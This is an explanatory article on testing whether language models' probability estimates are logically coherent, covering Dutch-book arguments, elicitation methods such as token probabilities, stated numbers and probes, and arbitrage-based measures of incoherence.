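# Measuring whether a language model's probabilities are logically consistent

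## Credences, coherence and the number of combinations

To test a language model's coherence, a tester asks it how likely several logically related statements are, then checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, if a model gives one candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and gives a 70% chance that somebody else will win, the figures add up to 120% instead of 100%. The tester knows before anyone has voted that at least one of them is wrong. This example comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The underlying mathematics dates back to work in the 1930s on probability as a degree of belief.

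The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare the forecasts with what happened, but for many questions the outcome isn't known in time. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so no answer key existed when they published it. Past questions with known answers are only a partial substitute, because the model's training text may have included the outcome, and some kinds of question have no suitable precedent, as with pandemics before 2020.

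Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that judgements beyond human ability raise the same difficulty. They examined Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, so no human can grade its evaluation of a single position. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not affect the winning chances, but they found positions where doing so changed the program's estimate of those chances by up to 69%. At least one of the two estimates had to be badly wrong, though the test does not show which.

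### Statements, credences and atoms

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.7 in "it will rain tomorrow" means believing there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The credence in statement A is usually written P(A).

Take two basic statements, "it will rain tomorrow" and "the morning train will be late". Together they leave four possibilities open. Each possibility is an atom: one complete way of settling every basic statement as true or false. A person with a full set of opinions on the matter can spread a total weight of 1 over the atoms, for instance like this:

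| Atom | Weight |
|---|---|
| Rain, train late | 0.3 |
| Rain, train on time | 0.1 |
| Dry, train late | 0.2 |
| Dry, train on time | 0.4 |

The credence in any statement is the total weight of the atoms in which it is true. Rain gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, a late train gets 0.5, and "rain or a late train, or both" gets 0.6.

### The rules that credences must obey

A statement and its negation divide the atoms between them, so their credences add up to 1. If the credence in rain is 0.4, the credence in no rain has to be 0.6.

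If A cannot be true without B also being true, then every atom that counts towards A also counts towards B, so P(A) can be at most P(B). In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that assigns 50% to Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup must assign at least 50% to Argentina surviving the group stage.

For "A and B" the rules fix a range rather than a number. Let P(A) be 0.7 and P(B) be 0.8. Then A is false on atoms with a total weight of 0.3, and B is false on atoms with a total weight of 0.2. At most 0.5 of the weight lies where one or the other fails, which leaves at least 0.5 for both being true. The conjunction also implies A, so it can have no more than 0.7. In general:

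max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is 0.56 if A and B are independent. But coherence does not require independence, so an answer of 0.65 is not an error. The model may assign B a higher probability when A is true.

The matching range for "A or B" (or both) is

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

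which with the same numbers runs from 0.8 to 1. A further equation ties the two together: P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). It is easy to satisfy both ranges and still break the equation. A model that gives 0.5 to the conjunction and 0.8 to the disjunction is inside each range, yet those two figures sum to 1.3 where the basic credences sum to 1.5.

Conditional probability, P(B given A), is the credence in B on the supposition that A is true. The rule is P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). In the table above, rain has credence 0.4 and the train is late with credence 0.75 if it rains, so the credence that both happen is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. A credence must therefore equal the average of its conditional versions, weighted by how likely each condition is. The credence that the train is late if it stays dry is ⅓, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.5, which matches the original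 credence that the train is late.

Paleka and colleagues turned rules like these into ten consistency checks, each of which tests a small group of logically related credences, such as those for a statement and its negation.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Each of these checks tests part of what coherence requires. A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce them all. Formally, credences f₁ to fₙ in events E₁ to Eₙ are coherent if and only if some probability measure μ satisfies fᵢ = μ(Eᵢ) for every i (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*). In the table, this means the weight column can be filled with non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and produce all the stated credences together.

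Coherence is a property of a whole set of credences. A single credence of 0.37 in rain cannot be incoherent, because many weightings produce it. A set can be incoherent even when every pair of credences in it is coherent. For example, if exactly one of three runners will win a race, a credence of 0.5 in each runner is incoherent. Any two of these credences are compatible, since those two runners could each have half the chance of winning. But no weighting produces all three, because they add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

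A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, at the prices a person's own credences imply, that loses that person money whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) traces this result to a 1931 paper about a bookmaker who sets prices on events. This use of the word "coherent" goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had also mentioned the link between coherence and betting, but only in passing.

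The simplest case involves a statement and its negation. Suppose a bet on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a believer's credence is the price in dollars at which they will either buy or sell that bet. A believer with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $0.60 for each bet, or $1.20 in all. Exactly one bet pays out, so the believer loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences are 0.4, an opponent can buy both bets from the believer for $0.80 and collect $1.

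Coherent credences are safe from a sure loss. If the prices come from some weighting of the atoms, each bet has an average gain of zero under that weighting, and so does any bundle of bets. A bundle whose average gain is zero cannot lose on every atom. Conversely, for each basic rule of probability that a person might break, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to construct bets that guarantee a loss, much as in the rain example.

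Philosophers have long argued about what the sure loss proves. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker could reverse every bet to give that person a sure gain. These objections matter less when testing a language model, because the bets are imaginary. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) have the tester act as the opponent, and they use the profit the opponent could guarantee as one measure of how incoherent the answers are. The theorem ensures that if the tested credences conflict in any way, some set of bets will produce a sure loss.

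### Accuracy, calibration and paraphrase

Coherent credences can be absurdly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns probability 1 to a single atom, so every credence is 0 or 1 and every rule holds. No opponent can guarantee a profit, because all the bets would break even if that atom were true.

Incoherence does, however, always carry some avoidable inaccuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between credences and outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. The person with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains, while someone with 0.5 in each scores 0.25 either way. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome, and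 that no set of credences beats a coherent set in this way. The theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous scoring rule under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. The avoidable inaccuracy may be tiny (0.01 in the rain example) compared with the inaccuracy that comes from not knowing the facts.

The theorem also guarantees only that some better coherent set exists, not that a given repair will find it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes an experiment that moved a language model's raw credences to coherent values without further training. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on pairs of paraphrases, because forcing two wordings to agree moved estimates that were near chance further from the truth.

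Calibration is different from coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if the fraction of statements that turn out to be true matches the credence they were given, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a credence of 0.7 are true. Unlike coherence, calibration can only be measured once the outcomes are known. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to every statement, and is asked whether each of the three runners will win and whether each will not win. Whoever wins, exactly three of the six statements are true, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on this list. But the same forecaster would pay $1.50 for three bets, one on each runner, that return a total of $1.

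The same forecaster, by answering 50% to everything, passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues list. These include the negation check, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the implication check, and the ranges for "and" and "or". It fails the product rule for conditional probability (0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, but the stated credence in the conjunction is 0.5), a longer version of that rule with three statements, and a rule that splits "A or B" into A and "B but not A". A high pass rate therefore means rather little unless we know which checks were included.

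Giving the same answer to a paraphrase is one of the seven. Two wordings of one statement are true on the same atoms, so coherence requires equal credences. If the credences differ, an opponent can profit by buying a bet at the lower price and selling it at the higher. But a model can give the same credence to every wording of a statement and still have incoherent credences across different statements.

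### How fast the combinations grow

If n basic statements can each be true or false independently of the rest, there are 2ⁿ atoms. A compound statement, however long, is either true or false at each atom, and two statements that agree on every atom are logically equivalent. With two possibilities for each of the 2ⁿ atoms, there are 2^(2ⁿ) logically distinct statements.

| Basic statements | Atoms | Logically distinct statements |
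|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | a number with some 340 trillion digits |

Five basic statements generate so many combinations that a tester asking about one per second would need about 136 years to cover them all, even without conditional questions.

Researchers on betting markets faced these numbers well before anyone put such questions to language models. *Combinatorial Betting* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2007) describes a market on the 2008 US presidential election in which people could bet on any logical combination of the fifty state results, such as a Democratic win in California and in either Nevada or New Mexico. This market corresponds to the bottom row of the table. Ordinary betting avoids the problem by ignoring the logical relations between bets. *Complexity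 of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) points out that at a racetrack, money placed on a horse to win does not directly affect the odds on that horse finishing in the top two, although logically it should. Similarly, when a language model answers each question in a separate conversation, nothing outside the model links one answer to another.

A tester might ask only for the fifty state credences and a few dozen combinations of them. Coherence would still depend on whether a suitable weighting of all 10¹⁵ atoms exists, and checking this is computationally hard in general.

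Known relations between the basic statements help by ruling out atoms. The race with three runners has three atoms instead of eight. Andrews and Sarkar used this by sorting a stock's return on a given day into four bins, one of which has to be right. Four atoms allow 16 statements, or 14 without the one that is always true and the one that is always false, so they could put all 14 to a model. Over four days the same bins give 256 atoms and about 10⁷⁷ statements, so they had to select which ones to test. Adding statements to the list can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it, so a model that shows no incoherence on a short list may still contradict itself on statements outside it.

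## What counts as a language model's credence

People usually infer each other's credences from conversation or behaviour, such as the odds at which someone will bet. A language model's credences can be measured in more ways, which often give different numbers. Elicitation is the procedure a tester uses to obtain a credence from a model. Incoherent numbers may result from the elicitation rather than from incoherent beliefs.

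A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. These probabilities are about the next token, whereas a credence is about a statement about the world. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways to get a credence from a model's output: asking the model for a number, reading the probability it assigns to a word such as "true", and counting how often it gives each answer over many runs. Researchers also look for credences in a model's internal activity and in its choices between bets.

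### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely a statement is and use the number it gives. Because the model samples tokens at random, it may answer 70% on one run and 80% on the next, so its probabilities for a statement and its negation can fail to sum to 100% by chance. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, reduced this noise by asking five times and taking the mean.

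Averaging does not correct a model's tendency to give certain numbers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from the language model Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 70% of the answers either 0.95 or 0.05. Coarse answers can be incoherent even if the estimates behind them are coherent. In a race between three equally matched runners, each has a ⅓ chance of winning, but a forecaster who rounds to the nearest tenth gives each of them 0.3, for a total of 0.9 instead of 1.

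A tester with access to the token probabilities can skip the random draw. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a definition of credence on this basis. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, and do the same for all those that amount to no. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

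If the yes-replies have a total probability of 0.45, the no-replies 0.15, and evasions and refusals the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. In practice, testers usually count only the literal replies "yes" and "no".

This method has its own distortions. If the model is likely to open with some other phrase, the ratio depends on the small probability left for "yes" and "no". The model may also give "no" extra probability after questions of a certain form, whatever they are about, in which case both a statement and its negation get too low a credence.

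### Frequencies over repeated samples

If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs when asked who directed *Fight Club*, a tester can infer a credence of about 95%. But the frequency depends on settings that the tester chooses. The main one is temperature. The model first computes a score x for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

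where T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the tokens that were already ahead.

Changing the sampling temperature can make a model's answer frequencies incoherent, even though the model itself stays the same. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win, and a model that can only answer yes or no is asked about each runner separately. At temperature 1, it says yes with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10, which add up to 0.63. Near temperature zero, the model always says no, so all three frequencies are 0.

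Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded is the least arbitrary choice because it matches the distribution the model learned in training. Even then, they see no good explanation of why the frequency of a model's answers should reveal its credences. For example, a person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed a film might well name him every time they are asked.

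### Probes and bets

A probe is a small separate model that takes the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a sentence, and estimates whether the sentence is true. It is usually trained on sentences of known truth value. A probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, but it may pick up a feature that merely coincides with truth in the training sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their earlier test of a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Incoherent readings from such a probe are therefore weak evidence that the model itself is incoherent.

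Pass rates for probes also need careful interpretation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) required a probe's probabilities for each pair of statements to satisfy four inequalities at once. No model passed on more than 0.206% of the pairs in any subject area. One likely reason is that the probabilities that set the upper limits were often close to zero, so a slight excess counted as a violation.

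The classical way to measure a person's credences is to offer them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about them. Testers can still pose hypothetical choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presents the same choice to models in three ways. The first prompt is an instruction to act if the probability of an event is above one third. The second makes the penalty for missing an event twice the penalty for a false alarm. The third offers a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. If the event has probability p, a bet that wins r points or loses one has a positive expected value when p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1). With r = 2 this threshold is again one third, so a model that maximises expected value would act in the same cases under all three prompts.

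Weaker models did not, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. A model that refuses an even bet on rain and an even bet on no rain appears to have a credence below 0.5 in both, but mere reluctance to bet would lead to the same refusals.

### One model, two sets of credences

Li and colleagues compared two of these methods on the same questions. They used 100 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence is entailed by the first, contradicted by it or neither, and 60 medical research questions, each with an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer. For each of the three possible labels, they asked separately whether it was true that the label was X and whether it was true that the label was not X, which gave 480 negation pairs.

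They asked Qwen3.8-27B the questions with its reasoning mode switched off, and took credences from both the first token of the answer and a stated number. They also tested Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. The miss in the table is the distance between 1 and the sum of the two credences in a pair.

| Source of the credences | Mean miss | Mean signed error | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
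|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |

The probabilities Qwen assigns to statements are far too low when measured from its first token and slightly too high when it states them as numbers. For the label "entailment", the first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the label being correct and only 0.42 for its being incorrect.

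Because exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent credences must average ⅓ over the three single-label questions and ⅔ over their negations. Qwen's first-token credences fell short by 0.095 on the single labels and by 0.169 on the negations. The word "not" can't fully explain the shortfall, which was larger (0.232) when the question asked whether the label was "either Y or Z". But Qwen put little probability on "yes" and "no" for many of these either-or questions. When Li and colleagues dropped answers with less than 0.8 on those words, the mean miss for the either-or wording fell from 0.343 to 0.278, so the low probability on "yes" and "no" explains only part of the miss.

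Random variation explains little of the incoherence. Li and colleagues estimate that a coherent system that varied as much between repeats as Jev would miss by 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's actual miss. The corresponding figure for Qwen's first-token credences was 0.006. They conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how one reads the credences. The source of the rest is harder to identify because they used only one wording for each kind of question, and part of the miss may be a reaction to wording in general.

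### Opposite claims and paraphrases

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) compares the effect of negation with that of paraphrase in three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The models simulate people influencing each other's opinions. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own current probability that it is true and their neighbours' reported probabilities, then gives a new probability. Imel and Qi then replaced the claim with its negation and every probability p with 1 − p. The information is the same, so the two answers should add up to 1.

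Qwen's pairs of answers added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, and to 1.19 across 48 real claims from fact-checkers. In the simulated situations, the average dropped to about 0.89 when the prompt included the original source text, which suggests that the higher sums don't come from a fixed tendency to agree with whatever claim the model is shown.

The comparison with paraphrase used 24 small invented scenarios with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, so that both a claim and its opposite could be stated without "not". Switching to the opposite claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase. Even so, most pairs had no error. When the prompt contained evidence of the outcome, the probabilities in 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly 1, so the average discrepancy came from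 a minority of pairs with large errors.

Imel and Qi also distinguish incoherent averages from incoherent single draws. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, both to a claim and to its opposite. Both averages are 0.5, so they sum to 1 as they should, but the sum of a single pair of answers misses 1 by 0.3 on average. Only repeated sampling can distinguish this random error from a persistent one. In their tests the error was mostly persistent. With evidence in the prompt, Llama's answers missed by 0.184 when paired one by one and by 0.168 after averaging 80 draws of each.

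A simple repair makes any such pair coherent. If q is the answer to the claim and r the answer to its opposite, the repair replaces q with (q + 1 − r)/2 and r with 1 minus that value. Answers of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4. This lowers the Brier score, averaged over the two versions, by a quarter of the squared discrepancy, which is 0.01 here. After several rounds of simulation, though, the repair beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. The model also never gave the repaired figure, so it is odd to call it the model's credence.

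### Coherent estimates behind incoherent reports

An older study proposed a mechanism by which coherent estimates could lead to incoherent answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero for coherent credences, for example

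P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

When such expressions are calculated from people's judgments, the result is near zero if there are as many plus terms as minus terms. With one extra plus term the result is too high, and with two it is about twice as far off. The four models showed the same pattern. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' responses also varied most for answers near 0.5, as people's do.

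Their preferred explanation is the Bayesian Sampler, a theory from the psychology of human judgement. It assumes that a coherent probability θ exists in the mind, but that the person has access to it only through N random samples, which they combine with a prior expectation centred on 0.5. If β is the strength of this prior, the average report is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.2 is reported as 0.25 and its negation, 0.8, as 0.75, which add up to 1. But if three runners each have an underlying probability of ⅓, each report is about 0.36, and the three add up to 1.08. The reports therefore pass a negation check but fail a check on three outcomes, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. With no samples (N = 0), every report is 0.5.

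Zhu and Griffiths offered the link to language models as a conjecture, and a rival theory based on random noise fits their data about as well. Jev's answers, which come from a much newer system, only partly fit a pull towards 0.5. They were 0.047 too high on single labels and 0.043 too low on "either Y or Z", as the pull predicts, but they were 0.007 too high on negated labels, where it predicts answers that are too low.

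### Whether the numbers are beliefs

The Bayesian Sampler presupposes an underlying belief, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to report their own confidence honestly, and well-calibrated numbers wouldn't show that a model does, since it could produce them by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have credences, the usual methods of measuring them may not track them.

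Hofweber and colleagues hold that beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed if they predict the text, whether or not it is true, so on this view they are not beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give such states the goal of truth, and then they may be beliefs. A model with that goal also has a reason to be coherent, because incoherence always reduces accuracy.

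Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence does not require coherence. A model may assent to a statement and to its negation and still have credences in both, in which case it is irrational. Under this definition, Qwen's first-token numbers would be real but badly incoherent credences, though only approximately, since the full definition counts more replies than "yes" and "no". That is hard to accept if a habit of answering "no" produced them. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the account to what a model reveals in its answers, so it does not work for a model that lies. They admit that inconsistent answers are hard to interpret, since a model that learned from contradictory text may be reproducing that text correctly.

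For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence is part of what makes something a belief. They look for an internal representation of truth and judge it by four standards:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of probability, extends to combinations of statements and survives rewording.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
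- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output. A researcher can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and coherence alone is not enough, since "true and easy to verify" or "believed by most Westerners" may be nearly as coherent as truth. The disagreement with Hofweber and colleagues affects how to interpret a test. If the probabilities a model gives a statement and its negation sum to something far from one, that is evidence of irrational beliefs on one account and evidence that the tester has not found a belief at all on the other.

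Smolin and Wilder ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it does, leaving aside the question of inner states. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets, and inferred a single number between 0 and 1 to account for all of them. In the strongest models, a number inferred from some of the outputs put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. One stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power in these models, but much less in weaker ones.

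This is good evidence that a strong model's stated number is related to its decisions. It isn't evidence of probabilistic coherence, because all 16 outputs concern the same event. A model could pass and still give that event and its negation credences that add up to 1.2.

Smolin and Wilder also ask what the belief would belong to. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before. If a tester asks about a statement in one conversation and its negation in another, the model may have reasoned its way to different conclusions in the two. The pair of answers could then fail the consistency check even if the credences within each conversation were coherent.

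Andrews and Sarkar make the most modest claim, that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. The arithmetic of Dutch books doesn't depend on beliefs, since somebody who bets at incoherent prices loses the same amount wherever the prices came from. But on this view, an incoherence score by itself cannot show that a model is confused or hiding something.

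### When two methods disagree

If Qwen3.8-27B has a single credence in each statement, its first-token numbers and its stated numbers cannot both be that credence. The comparison does not show which of them is, or whether either is. An incoherence score therefore describes the combination of a model, an elicitation method and a prompt. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, even irrelevant remarks in the prompt made stock forecasts more incoherent.

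Anyone who will act on a model's probabilities should test the ones they will use. If a program flags documents according to the first token, the relevant error is 0.293, however good the stated numbers are. An error is stronger evidence about the model itself if it persists when the method changes. Qwen's negation pairs fail under both methods, so it is reasonable to say that the model handles these questions inconsistently. But the direction of the error reverses between methods, so the results don't justify saying that Qwen is biased towards "no".

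The choice of method can also change which model looks better. Freedman and Toni counted how often seven older models' scores for a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1. On average, this happened in 72% of cases when they asked a model for a number directly and in 71% when they calculated the score from arguments the model had written for and against the claim. Although the averages were close, Llama 3 improved from 94% to 72%, while Gemma got worse, from 66% to 84%.

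The measurement method can itself make a model's probabilities coherent or incoherent. Jev's probabilities for a multiple-choice question always add up to 1 because the system normalises them. Its probabilities from three separate yes-or-no questions about the same labels add up to 1.14, and the two formats differ by an average of 0.09 for a given label. Each format is usable alone, but anyone who sets betting prices using both is open to a Dutch book.

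Even after choosing a method, a tester has to decide how to summarize the errors, and that choice can change which model looks more coherent. Qwen's stated probabilities were off by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of the negation pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev's. But Qwen's errors in those pairs were much larger, so its average error was about twice Jev's.

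## How to measure the amount of incoherence

The existence of a Dutch book cannot distinguish a small inconsistency from a large one. The size of the guaranteed win can't either, because a bettor who can win $0.20 for certain can also win $2,000 by making every bet 10,000 times as large. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. A graded measure needs either a limit on the bets or a measure of how far the credences are from coherent ones. For several natural limits, the two approaches give the same number.

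### The set of coherent credences

Suppose a host gives each of three guests a 50% chance of coming to dinner and is certain that no two will both come. Let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third guest will come. The host has six credences: 0.5 in each of A, B and C, and 0 in each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C".

Any five of these six credences are coherent, but all six together are not. Without the credence in "B and C", for instance, the host could put half the weight on the first guest coming alone and half on the other two coming together. But if no two guests come together, the chances of the three guests coming can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5. A tester who applied only the consistency check for "and", one pair of guests at a time, would find no error.

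We can examine all six at once with an incidence matrix M, which has a row for each statement and a column for each atom. An entry is 1 if the statement is true in that atom and 0 if it is false.

| | Nobody | A only | B only | C only | A, B | A, C | B, C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
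| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If atom j has weight πⱼ, the credence in statement i is the sum of Mᵢⱼπⱼ over all atoms, and the whole list of credences is the matrix product Mπ. The lists produced by all possible weightings π form a solid shape whose corners are the columns of M. This shape is called the marginal polytope, and its points are the coherent lists of credences, as Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) explain in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*. For a statement and its negation, the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the polytope is the line segment between those two points. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 are incoherent because the point (0.5, 0.6) lies slightly off that segment.

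The host's polytope has eight corners in six dimensions. Every point in it satisfies

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) ≤ 1

The left side is 0 if no guests come, 1 if one comes, 2 − 1 = 1 if two come, and 3 − 3 = 0 if all three come. Since it never exceeds 1 on any atom, no weighted average of its values can exceed 1, but the host's credences give 1.5.

### Arbitrage profit

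Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by letting an imaginary bettor trade at the stated credences with a total stake of at most 1. The stake is what a bet pays if it wins, so a bet on A with stake 1/6 costs 1/12 at a credence of 0.5. Write bᵢ for the stake on statement i, with a negative number for a bet that the bettor sells, and pᵢ for the credence. On atom j that bet earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is the largest amount the bettor can be sure of:

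maximise t, subject to

- Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every atom j
- Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold turns this into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that fast standard software can solve. But the program has one constraint for each atom, so it grows with the number of atoms.

In one of the more incoherent sets of answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected, a model gave a stock's return, measured in standard deviations, a 0.4000 chance of falling between −1 and 0, a 0.3833 chance of falling between 0 and 1, and a 0.8167 chance of falling between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor who buys bets on the two narrow ranges and sells a bet on the wide one, with a third of the stake on each, earns 0.0334/3 = 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

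The same arithmetic gives a profit of 0.05 for credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation, because they add up to 1.1 and the excess of 0.1 is divided by two bets. In each case, the profit is also the smallest amount by which the credences would have to change to become consistent, if they all changed by the same amount. Here, lowering both credences by 0.05 makes them add up to 1.

This holds for every list of statements. The arbitrage profit equals the largest single adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent credences, where "nearest" means that this largest adjustment is as small as possible:

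arbitrage profit = min over π of maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the worst atom by the worst weighting of atoms. An average is never below its smallest term, and a weighting can put everything on the worst atom, so the bettor's guaranteed profit is the same either way. For a given weighting π, the bettor's average gain is Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).
2. Let the bettor see the weighting before betting. This looks like a great advantage, but the minimax theorem of game theory implies that it is worth nothing here. The theorem applies because the gain is linear in the bets and in the weighting, and because both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded.
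3. Find the best bets against a known weighting. Each unit staked on statement i earns the gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ, so the bettor puts the whole stake on the statement with the largest gap. An opponent who wants to limit the damage picks the weighting that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the formula above.

A tester can confirm a score by hand by finding a set of bets that guarantees some profit and a coherent set of credences whose largest difference from the model's credences equals that profit. The bets show that the score is at least that high, and the coherent credences show that it is no higher.

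The bettor sells the host bets on A, B and C and buys bets on the three conjunctions from the host, with a stake of 1/6 on each bet. The sales bring in 3 × 1/12 = 1/4, and the bets on the conjunctions cost nothing because the host thinks the conjunctions are impossible.

| Guests who come | Income from sales | Paid out on A, B, C | Collected on conjunctions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
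| One | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Two | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Three | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 1/4 |

The bettor is guaranteed at least 1/12, or about 0.083. Weights of 1/4 on each atom where exactly one guest comes and 1/12 on each atom where exactly two come sum to 1. Under these weights, each guest comes with probability 1/4 + 2/12 = 5/12, and each pair with probability 1/12. Each of these six probabilities differs from the original credence by 1/12, so no bettor can guarantee more than 1/12.

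### Other limits and other distances

Because the total stake is limited, a second contradiction of the same size doesn't raise the measured incoherence. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain allow an arbitrage profit of 0.1. If the same person also gives 0.6 to a train strike and 0.6 to no strike, the profit is still 0.1, because dividing a fixed stake between two equally profitable opportunities earns no more than putting it all on one.

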